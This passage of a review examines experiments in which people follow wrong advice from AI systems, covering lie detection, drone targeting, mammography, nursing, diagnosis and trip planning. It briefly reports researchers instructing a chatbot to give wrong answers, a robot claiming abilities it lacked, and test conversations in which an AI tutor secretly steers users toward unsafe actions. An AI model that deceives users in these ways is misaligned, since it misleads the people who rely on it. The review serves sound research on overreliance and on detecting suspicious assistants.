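|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | no | 30.1% | 25.5% | 21.5% |
| 20% | yes | 25.5% | 25.1% | 13.6% |
| 40% | no | 39.8% | 37.5% | 24.3% |
| 40% | yes | 41.8% | 44.0% | 17.1% |
| 60% | no | 37.4% | 47.9% | 24.9% |
| 60% | yes | 36.2% | 46.2% | 22.9% |

People who did not know their advisor's quality switched about equally often whichever advisor they had. When asked how many of the AI's five guesses were right, they said about three on average in every group. That was accurate for the superior advisor but far too high for the inferior one, whose advice lowered their accuracy by 4.6 points.

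Disclosure made people switch less to the two weaker advisors and had little effect on switching to the superior one, which raised accuracy by about 10 points with or without disclosure. The evidence that disclosure protects accuracy is weak for the inferior advisor. The informed and uninformed groups both ended at about 25% accuracy, and the informed group lost less only because it had started lower, before anyone had learned anything about the advisor. The evidence is better for the average advisor, where the informed group finished 6.5 points ahead.

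Each advisor also had its own five transcripts, and the inferior advisor's were the hardest for people, so comparisons between advisors partly reflect how hard the transcripts were. This problem does not affect comparisons between informed and uninformed people with the same advisor.

### A robot that disagrees at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested advice unrelated to the right answer. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each marking the people there as enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. To make participants take the task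 seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike.

The robot disagreed on half of the 12 trials, regardless of whether the participant was right.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 people online |
| Right at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
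| Changed their identification after disagreement | 58.3% | 67.3% |

The Houston Herald reported these results as a fall in accuracy from about 70% to around 50%, but that describes only the trials on which the robot disagreed. When it agreed, people almost always kept their answer, so their accuracy hardly changed. Over all trials, accuracy would have fallen to about 63% in the first experiment and 53% in the second, losses of roughly 9 and 12 points.

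The participants were selective about accepting the robot's view. In the first experiment, those who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had rated their initial confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed it. People were also less willing to change their minds when they had first identified the targets as civilians.

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the first experiment, people followed a life-sized robot in the room about as often as the same robot on a screen. In the second, they changed their identifications after 67.9% of disagreements with a talkative humanoid and after 65.1% with a plain machine that showed its verdict as text. The robot's perceived competence mattered more. Participants in the second experiment rated its ability at the task at 3.78 on a five-point scale and their own at 2.85. Those who rated the robot higher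 relative to themselves changed their answers more often.

### Whether people were wrong to follow the advice

In a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, people predicted whether students would pass a class, some of them with advice from an AI. The researchers said the AI was 85% accurate, and its accuracy in the practice examples matched this. In the main task it was right only about 60% of the time, because the researchers had trained it without three important facts about each student. When the AI was wrong, participants who used it did worse than people working alone. Rastogi and colleagues attributed this to anchoring bias, the tendency to stay too close to a starting point. *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) argues that people who think an AI is better at the task than they are have good reason to follow it when unsure.

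Collins replies that people can avoid all harm from an AI's errors only by ignoring it completely. That would be unreasonable if they have been told, and have seen evidence, that it is 85% accurate. Using information is not a bias just because the information turns out to be false. To call the behaviour biased, a researcher would need to show that people trusted the AI more than their information justified.

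This objection applies to the four sets of experiments to different degrees. Holbrook's robot claimed it could analyse the images when it could not, although it also warned it was fallible. Shaw and Nave secretly instructed a capable chatbot to give wrong answers. Marcoccia and colleagues used real answers from a real model, and Bhattacharya and colleagues used real guesses, but both chose questions that made the AI look worse than it normally would. In all four, people who knew only that AI systems are often right would have had some reason to trust the advice.

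Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's reluctance to say "I don't know" to their film questions cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But whether delegation is sensible depends on what people had reason to believe, and the participants did not know that the questions had been chosen to make the AI fail. They also never learned whether their answers were right. Someone who is 30% sure of an answer and thinks an AI is right most of the time should use the AI's answer.

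The same is true of declining to answer. Without a financial incentive, participants lost nothing by answering wrongly, so they had little reason to say "I don't know" once they had a plausible answer. With the incentive, the payment rule made it worthwhile to answer whenever the chance of being right was above 50%. Participants in Study 2 who had both AI advice and the incentive reported average confidence of 73.5 out of 100, so answering made sense given what they believed. Their mistake was believing the AI, and the experiment cannot show whether they should have doubted it.

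In the film experiments, people with access to a bad advisor were much less accurate than the groups without AI, which shows that such access can displace knowledge people already have. There was also some evidence that people were not using their best judgment. Offering them 10 cents per question led them to ask for less advice and get more answers right, so at least some could have done better even without the money. But it may also be reasonable to put little effort into film trivia when nothing depends on it.

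A better test is whether people still follow an advisor they know is poor. In the lie-detection experiment, participants who knew that their advisor was right on one transcript in five still switched to its guess on 13.6% of transcripts. Reasonable trust can't easily explain those switches, because a random guess would have been right more often than this advisor. Participants who did not know the advisor's accuracy switched on 21.5% of transcripts, and reasonable trust may explain much of the difference.

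The feedback in Shaw and Nave's third study provides a weaker test. Participants who received feedback still followed 57.7% of the chatbot's wrong answers. But they could use the chatbot on only six puzzles and did not consult it on all of them, so they had little chance to learn how unreliable it was. A chatbot that is right half the time is also worth following on a puzzle one has no idea how to solve. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational".

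The objection concerns whether the participants are to blame and does not reduce the measured harm. People who don't know that their system has broken are in much the same position as these participants. They trust it because similar systems have usually been right. The experiments are less informative about how often people would follow an advisor they had already seen fail many times.

What might reduce the harm also depends on whether the trust was reasonable. If people follow bad advice because they have been misinformed, accurate information should help, whereas general warnings to be sceptical could make them reject good advice too. Collins points out that in the experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, every measure that made people follow wrong advice less often also made them follow right advice less often, so overall accuracy barely changed. The newer experiments show that this trade-off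 is avoidable. Pay and feedback led Shaw and Nave's participants to reject more wrong answers and accept more right ones. When people were told how accurate an advisor was, they relied less on the poor advisors and kept nearly all of the benefit of the good one.

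## Experiments with doctors, nurses and other professionals

The volunteers who answered film questions and judged game-show contestants had no training in those tasks. A radiologist or a nurse knows much more about the job and might spot a bad recommendation that a layperson would accept. But professionals also have more right answers to lose, so wrong advice can lower their accuracy just as much even if they resist it more often. A novice who is right 50% of the time alone and gives up 40% of those right answers under wrong advice drops 20 percentage points, to 30%. An expert who is right 80% of the time alone and gives up 25% of those answers also drops 20 points, to 60%.

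### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide on the next steps in care. The researchers had made up the system's suggestions. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

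| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Right category after a right suggestion | Right category after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that publishes the journal, describes this as a sharp drop in accuracy. But the radiologists never read mammograms without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how far their accuracy fell below its unaided level. The researchers acknowledged this, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. If the inexperienced radiologists would have got 50% right alone, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 30 percentage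 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 30.

It is also unclear whether the suggestions did harm overall. If the percentages in the table hold for the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists got about 62% of them right and the very experienced ones about 71%. The suggestions made the inexperienced group less accurate overall only if those radiologists would have got more than 62% right alone, which seems doubtful given that they rated their own skill at a median of 2 out of 10. They would have got 70% right by copying every suggestion.

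The inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a wrong suggestion when it put a mammogram in a more suspicious category than was correct. In a clinic, such errors would lead to unnecessary tests more often than to missed cancers.

Two smaller experiments did compare readings with and without AI. In one that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases both ways while the researchers tracked their eyes. Of the cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers found a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Missing a cancer because the AI didn't flag it is an omission error, like those Skitka's students made when their computer aid didn't announce an event. The researchers had deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong.

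*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers look for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries, in 20 brain scans. On some scans the AI marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. Among moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 60% to 47%, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, and a reader who no longer called a scan unremarkable may have been only slightly suspicious.

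### Losses in larger experiments

Larger experiments that also measured participants' unaided accuracy have found smaller losses. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory failure.

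Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy on two cases was 73.0%. It was 2.9 points higher with a standard model's predictions and 11.3 points lower with a systematically biased model's, a drop about four times the size of the gain. At those rates, the harm would cancel the benefit if about one patient in five received a biased prediction and the rest received standard ones.

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler used a real image classifier and tampered with its output. Their 302 participants, most of them dermatologists or dermatologists in training, assigned images of pigmented skin lesions to one of seven diagnoses. They then saw the classifier's probability for each diagnosis and could change their answer. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%.

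In a further test with 155 participants, the researchers altered the classifier's probabilities wherever they favoured the right diagnosis, so that they favoured a random wrong one instead. This turned a median gain of 9.5 points into a median loss of 6.3. In a blog post, *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler call it "a bit scary" that both novices and experts did worse with the faulty AI than without AI.

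In both experiments above, the researchers arranged for the advice to be bad, whereas *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested a classifier that made its own mistakes. The classifier had done well on images from the dataset its developers trained it on, but it was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations from an Australian hospital. It only had to decide whether the patient had an abnormality such as a fracture, so random guessing would have done almost as well. In one case it gave a wrong diagnosis with 99.3% confidence.

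Fifty-four student and 40 qualified radiographers each interpreted three examinations. They first answered from the images alone, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced an AI classifier, and finally saw the classifier's yes-or-no diagnosis with its confidence as a percentage.

| | Classifier right: accuracy before and after its advice | Classifier wrong: accuracy before and after its advice |
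|---|---|---|
| Students | 44.3% → 57.3% | 59.0% → 49.4% |
| Qualified radiographers | 50.5% → 65.2% | 68.6% → 64.3% |
| Everyone | 49.2% → 62.6% | 62.3% → 57.5% |

When the classifier was wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points, compared with 4.3 for qualified radiographers and 4.8 for the whole sample. This difference is based on only 92 final answers. The researchers averaged accuracy across examinations. Pooling the individual answers instead gives a fall of about 6 points for students and 4 for qualified radiographers.

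Another weakness of the before-and-after comparison is that participants gave their first answers about one image at a time but their final answers about a whole examination, after seeing all of its images. The extra images would probably have improved their answers even without AI, so the gains in the table may be too large and the losses too small. This may also be why overall accuracy rose by 4.4 points for students and 7.5 for qualified radiographers even though the AI's advice was so poor.

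### Nurses who worried about the wrong patients

Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, describe an experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant assessed ten past intensive-care patients under four conditions:

- no AI
- a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention
- annotations that highlighted relevant data in the patient's record
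- both the prediction and the annotations

Participants rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Compared with working without AI, they performed 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

Good performance here meant high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the others, so it depended on the gap between the two. Unlike a share of right answers, this gap can fall by more than 100%, because it can become negative. Suppose a nurse's average concern is 7 for emergency patients and 3 for the others, a gap of 4 points. If misleading predictions move both averages to 5, the gap disappears, a fall of 100%. If they move the averages to 4.6 for emergency patients and 5.4 for the others, the nurse is more worried about the patients who are not in danger, and the gap is −0.8, a fall of 120%.

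The 120% figure therefore doesn't mean that nurses got everything wrong, and it can't be compared with a loss in percentage points. It applies to the worst predictions in the experiment, and an average over all the patients would not have shown it.

The algorithm struggled with some patients whom nurses assessed well without help. When it gave misleading predictions for these patients, the nurses consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. Because they were accurate on these cases when unaided, they had more accuracy to lose.

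### Why seeing the evidence didn't help

Participants in the nursing experiment could always see the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, so this was automation bias in the strict sense. The annotations even pointed to the relevant data. Annotations alone had an effect similar to that of the predictions, but weaker, and adding them to the predictions made no significant difference.

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that this was true even where the highlighted data didn't support the prediction. Rayo said that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else on the display. This was probably because nurses could turn the prediction directly into a rating, but had to work out for themselves what the annotated data meant.

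Further analyses suggested that participants could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones. Morey and colleagues conclude that the problem was not laziness or a decision to defer to the AI. If they are right, asking the nurses to try harder would achieve little. The nurses would also differ from the puzzle-solvers whom Shaw and Nave described as surrendering to a chatbot.

Jabbour and colleagues found a similar result with explanations. They showed about half of their clinicians which parts of the image had influenced the model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased models' explanations included irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Biased models still lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points among clinicians who saw the explanations, compared with 11.3 among those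 who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the radiography experiment, heatmaps alone reduced accuracy on examinations with an abnormality. It fell from about 66% to 58% after participants saw the heatmap and before they saw the classifier's diagnosis. A heatmap shows which parts of an image most influenced the model's output, but the reader still has to decide whether those are the right parts, which may be no easier than reading the X-ray.

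### Wrong advice from language models

A language model can also argue for its suggestion in fluent prose, which doctors might find more persuasive than a percentage. Sánchez calls this plausible but untested. The best evidence in the review is a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. One group could consult normal suggestions from a language model. The other group's suggestions contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of six written cases, and this group reasoned less accurately.

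The trial had no group that worked without a language model. Like the mammography experiment, it shows that wrong suggestions led to worse decisions than normal suggestions did, but not how much worse those decisions were than ones made without suggestions.

AI advice does not always influence doctors so strongly. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez also reviews, 50 physicians diagnosed complex cases with or without access to GPT-4. Those with access had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why access helped the physicians so little. They may have asked GPT-4 the wrong questions or dismissed good answers that contradicted their first impression.

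In another experiment, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it to either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### Whether experience protects

More experienced professionals generally did better under wrong advice. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists chose the right BI-RADS category more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. False alarms did not change how many brain scans very experienced readers rated unremarkable. Wrong advice also reduced the performance of qualified radiographers less than that of students.

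The very experienced mammogram readers were more accurate than the inexperienced ones when the advice was wrong, but they may have lost just as much accuracy because of it, or more. If they would have got 75% right alone and the inexperienced readers 45%, wrong suggestions lowered the experts' accuracy by about 30 points and the novices' by about 25. Without a measure of unaided accuracy, it is impossible to tell whether experience reduced the loss.

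Experience can reduce the loss from wrong advice, either because experts are better at recognising it or because they take less notice of all advice. Only the first is clearly good. The skin-cancer experiment shows signs of the second. Its experts changed their diagnosis 14.7% of the time, compared with 26.0% for the least experienced participants, and they gained less from good advice. The dermatologists in Liu's reanalysis also lost less partly because they were reluctant to change their minds.

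This reluctance was selective, though. When the skin-cancer experts were confident in their first diagnosis, they were usually right and the classifier didn't help them, but when they were unsure, they gained about 13 points. The least experienced participants tended to accept a contradictory prediction even when they had been confident. Much of the benefit of experience may therefore be knowing when to trust one's own judgment.

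The radiography results look even more like a real ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Qualified radiographers said they had changed their minds after 19.3% of the classifier's diagnoses, and students after 32.7%. Yet the qualified group gained slightly more than the students when the classifier was right and lost less when it was wrong. They apparently changed their minds less often but chose better when to do so, although the samples are too small for much confidence.

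Morey and colleagues are more pessimistic, writing that years of experience don't reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes. Their experiment is a weak test of this, because only 12 of the 462 participants were licensed nurses. Few of the other experiments included many experts either. The mammography experiment had five very experienced radiologists, and the test of faulty skin-cancer predictions had 14 people with more than ten years' experience. In the skin-cancer test, people at every level of experience did worse when the predictions were faulty, which is fairly good evidence that experience doesn't fully protect people.

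### Why the losses differ so much

The mammography results look far worse than the others partly because they compare wrong advice with right advice, while most of the other experiments compare wrong advice with no advice. Comparing wrong advice with right advice in all the experiments makes the difference smaller, but the mammography results still look worse.

| Experiment | Change with good advice | Change with bad advice | Difference between good and bad advice |
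|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | +2.9 points | −11.3 points | 14 points |
| Tschandl and colleagues | +9.5 points | −6.3 points | 16 points |
| Rainey and colleagues | +13.4 points | −4.8 points | 18 points |
| Dratsch and colleagues | not measured | not measured | 37 to 60 points |

Trust probably explains some of the remaining difference. The system gave the mammogram readers ten correct suggestions in a row at the start and was right on 38 of the 50 mammograms overall. The inexperienced readers rated its accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10. The radiographers had no such run of good advice, and their classifier was wrong on 43% of examinations. Their trust in AI fell by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 5 over three examinations. A higher error rate can therefore reduce the harm from each error if users notice the errors.

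People are also less likely to follow advice if they commit to an answer before seeing it. The skin-cancer and radiography participants did this, but the mammogram readers did not.

The way researchers score answers can also make the measured loss in accuracy larger or smaller. Readers in the mammogram experiment had to choose one exact category, so a wrong suggestion could make a right answer wrong by moving it one category. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 experiment with trainee doctors, instead groups the BI-RADS categories into benign, intermediate and malignant, so moving from one benign category to the other doesn't count as an error. In the respiratory experiment, clinicians assessed three possible causes for each patient. A clinician misled by the AI about pneumonia could still be right about heart failure, which may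 have reduced the average loss.

These experiments differ in all of these respects at once, so comparing them can't show how much each difference matters. Experience is the exception, because several experiments compared novices and experts on the same task.

### Invented errors and real ones

In the mammography experiment, the researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong, and in the skin-cancer one they altered a real classifier's output. The eye-tracking, brain-scan and radiography experiments used the AI's own mistakes. In the radiography experiment, participants' initial answers were right more often on the examinations that the classifier got wrong (62.3%) than on those it got right (49.2%). In the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, by contrast, people and AI tended to fail on the same cases. When a model's errors fall on cases that people find hard, fewer people start with a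 right answer that bad advice could change. Researchers who invent the errors can place them on hard or easy cases, which affects how many right answers are at risk.

Errors invented for experiments are also more frequent than real ones usually are. Sánchez points out that an AI that is wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms errs far more often than systems in clinical use. Rarer errors do less harm in total, but each may be harder to catch because users have had more reason to trust the system.

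MASAI, a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women, is the largest test of a real tool in Sánchez's review. It randomly assigned women to breast screening with AI support or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in standard screening, and were no more likely to raise a false alarm. These results reflect any cancers that radiologists missed because the AI misled them.

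## How the harm varies with task difficulty

In the intensive-care experiment, misleading predictions greatly worsened nurses' assessments of patients whom they assessed well without AI. Many people would expect bad advice to be most dangerous on hard tasks, because people need help with them, but that depends partly on what makes the task hard.

A task is hard for the person if few people get it right without advice, and hard for the AI if the AI often gets it wrong. It is complex if it requires weighing many pieces of information or completing many steps. These properties often occur together, but not always. Adding up a hundred prices is complex, but a careful person will get it right and a computer will hardly ever fail. Recognising that a colleague is joking is easy for most people and may be hard for an AI.

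Each kind of difficulty affects the harm differently. If a task is hard for people, their unaided accuracy h is low. If it is hard for the AI, the AI gives wrong advice more often. If it is complex, the advice takes more work to check, which may raise the rate of harmful switches w even when people could work out the answer with enough time.

### Two opposing forces

The loss in accuracy under wrong advice is roughly hw. As a task gets harder for people, w tends to rise, because people who are unsure give in more readily. But h falls, so people have fewer right answers to lose. Some invented numbers show how the two forces can combine:

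| Task (hypothetical) | Right without advice (h) | Right answers given up after wrong advice (w) | Loss (hw) | Right after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 10% | 9.5 points | 85.5% |
| Medium | 70% | 35% | 24.5 points | 45.5% |
| Hard | 35% | 60% | 21 points | 14% |

Here the loss is largest on the medium task. From the easy task to the medium task, w more than triples while h falls by only about a quarter. From the medium task to the hard task, h halves while w rises by about 70%, so the loss shrinks.

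The largest loss can also fall on the easy or the hard task. If people gave up 35% of their right answers on every task, the loss would be largest on the easy task, at about 33 points. If they instead gave up 90% on the hard task, the loss there would be 31.5 points, the largest of the three.

The last column is a poor guide to which task wrong advice does the most harm on, because it doesn't account for people who would have been wrong without the advice. On the hard task, 14% of people are right after wrong advice, but only 35% would have been right without it.

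Right advice also helps more on hard tasks, because there are more wrong answers to correct. If an advisor is right 40% of the time, and people accept its right and wrong advice equally often, their overall accuracy falls by 5.5 points on the easy task and 10.5 on the medium one, but rises by 3 on the hard one. The same poor advisor can therefore be harmful in one part of a job and slightly helpful in another.

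### Whether people follow advice more on hard tasks

Three online experiments from 2021, with 1,500 participants in total, tested whether people rely more on advice when a task is hard. Participants guessed how many people were in a photograph of a crowd, saw an estimate, and guessed again. The crowds ranged from 15 people to 5,000, and each easy picture was an enlarged quarter of a hard one. The researchers told participants that the estimate came either from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or from the average guess of 5,000 other people.

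The experiments measured the weight people gave the advice, where 0 means keeping the first guess and 1 means adopting the advised estimate. In the first experiment, where every estimate was correct, people gave the advice 0.15 more weight on hard pictures than on easy ones. The difference was 0.08 in a model that controlled for factors such as initial confidence. In all three experiments, difficulty raised the weight by about 0.04 more when people thought the advice came from an algorithm.

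In the third experiment, half of the estimates people received were double the true number. On easy pictures, the weight people gave to correct estimates was about 0.11 higher than the weight they gave to doubled ones. The published coefficients imply that people weighted the two about equally on hard pictures. This is plausible, because it is much easier to see that a crowd of 20 isn't 40 than that a crowd of 2,000 isn't 4,000. Difficulty may therefore make people both more willing to take advice and worse at judging it.

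All three experiments used the same counting task. Because the answers were estimates, the researchers could not count harmful switches. Earlier studies had found that difficulty either did not affect people's preference for algorithmic over human advice or even reduced it. But the drone experiment is consistent with the crowd-picture results, because participants who changed their minds after the robot disagreed had been less confident to begin with.

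### Complexity in trip planning

Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2024), in *Dealing with Uncertainty*, varied complexity directly. They asked 258 people to choose the route that minimized travel time and cost, and gave them four, eight or twelve facts to consider, such as traffic and weather. Some participants planned a trip for the present using exact values, while others planned one two weeks ahead using only ranges and probabilities.

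Each person planned three trips, first alone and then again after seeing an AI's recommendation, which was wrong for one of the three. Final accuracy across all trips was 79% with four facts, 58% with eight and 61% with twelve. It was also lower for future trips (60%) than for present trips (72%). The researchers concluded that people relied on the AI more, but less appropriately, when tasks were complex and uncertain. People's stated trust in the AI did not change with complexity or uncertainty.

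Liu reanalysed the trips for which the advice was wrong, with 43 people in each of six combinations of complexity and uncertainty. The share of people who were right ranged from 20.9% (9 of 43) in the worst group to 72.1% (31 of 43) in the best. The differences between levels of complexity were statistically significant (p < 0.001), which could mean that complexity leaves people much more vulnerable to bad advice.

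But the groups had differed almost as much before anyone saw the advice, so people in the worst groups did badly mainly because they found the trips hard. Across all six groups, 47.3% of people were right before the wrong recommendation and 45.7% after it. Once Liu controlled for accuracy before the advice, the remaining effect of complexity was not statistically significant (p = 0.119).

The percentages correspond to 122 people who were right before the wrong advice and 118 who were right after it. With a net loss of only four right answers, the experiment could hardly show whether complexity makes the harm larger or smaller.

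The published reliance ratios seem to contradict this. RSR, the share of right answers that people kept after receiving wrong advice, was 0.64 with four facts, 0.34 with eight and 0.38 with twelve, or about 0.45 on average. If people had given up more than half of their right answers, accuracy should have fallen by about 26 points, but it fell by 1.6.

A likely explanation is that each person received wrong advice only once. Someone whose first answer on that trip was wrong had no right answer to keep, so their RSR is undefined. If the researchers counted such people as zeros, the average would be roughly the share of people who were right both before and after the advice. The average of 0.45 is close to the 45.7% who were right afterwards. RSR would then have fallen with complexity because fewer people started with a right answer, not because more of them switched to the wrong advice.

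Other experiments on complexity had mixed results. People who predicted apartment prices had more trouble spotting an AI's errors when they had more features to consider. But when people used AI help to find a house that met either three or five requirements, the number of requirements made no significant difference to how well they did.

### Questions on which the AI is unsure

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) studied questions that were hard for the AI. They ran the language model GPT-5-mini 20 times on each of 1,886 questions and recorded its stated confidence. The questions ranged from graduate-level science to whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. They then analysed people's answers to 122 of the questions on which the model was least confident. Some people answered alone, while others first saw the model's two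 most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

| | Right alone | Right with suggestions | Adopted the AI's suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 77% |
| AI wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 61% |

When the AI was wrong, people adopted its suggestion 61% of the time, yet they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than people working alone. This difference could be due to chance, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 13, so a large average loss is unlikely. One reason is that people working alone were right only 19.3% of the time, so accuracy had little room to fall. Another is that people saw two suggestions, and the second was sometimes right when the AI's main answer was wrong.

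Xu and colleagues treat the 61% as evidence of overreliance. Even when overreliance doesn't lower accuracy, it is a serious problem for anyone who wants people to catch an AI's mistakes.

The average may hide harm on particular questions. The 122 questions came from a larger set of 191. On 15 of the 191, both suggestions were wrong, and most people who saw them answered incorrectly, while most people working alone answered correctly. Eight of the 15 were factual questions that people could look up online. Xu and colleagues propose that on tedious questions, people accept a wrong suggestion instead of doing the careful work that would have led them to the right answer. Only about three people in each group answered each question, so some of these reversals probably happened by chance. If the explanation is right, though, complexity is most dangerous when people can find the answer but only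 with effort, because many would have been right without the suggestion and are strongly tempted not to check it.

On the questions about suspicious assistants, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so users could not rely on it to tell which questions were hard for the model. People and the model also tended to make different mistakes on these questions. In one set of conversations, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get the user to do something unsafe. People noticed attempts to obtain a researcher's email address that the model missed, and the model detected suspicious links that people missed. Advice from this model would often be wrong on conversations that people judge correctly alone, where wrong advice can do the most harm.

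The participants were online workers, not specialists, and only 46 of them saw the suggestions. Experts would get more of the science questions right without help, so wrong advice on those questions could lower their accuracy more.

### Errors like people's own, and errors unlike them

Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, controlled where an advisor's errors fell. They used three tasks with 50 cases each:

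- whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years
- whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again
- whether a person in a photograph was over or under 21

To measure how hard each case was, the researchers first had 305 people answer without advice. They then created advisors that were wrong on the cases people found hardest, the cases they found easiest, or random cases. Within each task, they compared advisors with the same overall accuracy.

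Another 596 people each worked with one of these advisors, answering every case before and after the advice. In a practice round of 25 cases, they learned after each case whether they and the advisor had been right. In the next 25, they received no feedback but earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

When the advisor disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 43% of the time if its errors were on hard cases, compared with 26% if they were on easy ones. A rough reconstruction from the published averages gives the loss under wrong advice:

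| Where the advisor's errors fell | First answers right on those cases (h) | Harmful switches (w) | Loss (hw) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases people find hard | about 28% | about 34% | about 9 points |
| Random cases | about 65% | about 21% | about 14 points |
| Cases people find easy | about 91% | about 12% | about 11 points |

People gave up a far larger share of their right answers on hard cases, but they had so few to begin with that they lost the least there. The middle row has the largest loss, as in the invented example, but this is weak evidence that the loss peaks at medium difficulty, because the random cases were a mixture of easy and hard ones and the estimated losses differ by only a few points.

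The advisors' reputations may also explain part of the difference in w. By the time people received wrong advice, they had often seen the advisor make other mistakes. They rated the advisor that failed on easy cases as about 6 percentage points less accurate than the one that failed on hard cases, although the two were equally accurate. They may therefore have resisted wrong advice on easy cases partly because they trusted that advisor less. They also accepted only about 36% of its corrections, compared with 47% of the other advisor's.

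Even so, people's overall accuracy improved slightly more with the advisor that failed on easy cases. Its advice was right on the hard cases, where people needed it, and they rejected most of its mistakes. An organisation choosing between two equally accurate systems might therefore prefer the one whose errors staff can recognise, even if they like it less. However, the nurses' results suggest that staff may not recognise those errors.

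### Whether easy mistakes expose a faulty advisor

People can recognise errors on easy tasks, so such errors might lead them to stop using a faulty advisor sooner. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected errors on easy tasks to put people off more than errors on hard ones. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures were either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex.

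Participants then said how much they would pay for a chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success would earn 50 cents. A random price determined whether they got to use it, so they had no reason to bid more or less than they thought the chance was worth.

Average bids for a chance to use the tool fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. At the success rates people had just seen, that chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, so bids fell by only 6 cents while the value fell by 20. Some people may have bid low from the start because they had to write their own descriptions for the new diagrams and doubted their ability to use the tool.

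Bids differed little between people who had seen the AI make errors on easy diagrams and those who had seen errors on hard ones. The first group bid 23 cents on average and the second 25 cents, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.161). There were some signs that errors on easy diagrams mattered more. They lowered people's ratings of how useful AI would be to them by more than errors on hard diagrams did. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five errors on easy diagrams also bid less than those who saw five on hard diagrams. The researchers had not planned that last comparison, so it needs repeating.

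An error on an easy case can be strong evidence that a system is broken. A working skin-lesion classifier will sometimes misjudge an ambiguous mole, but one with two swapped labels will also misjudge the obvious ones. Someone who treats both errors as ordinary mistakes will be slow to suspect a fault. The bids suggest that many people treat them alike, although the experiment measured willingness to pay and participants never had to decide whether to accept a particular piece of advice.

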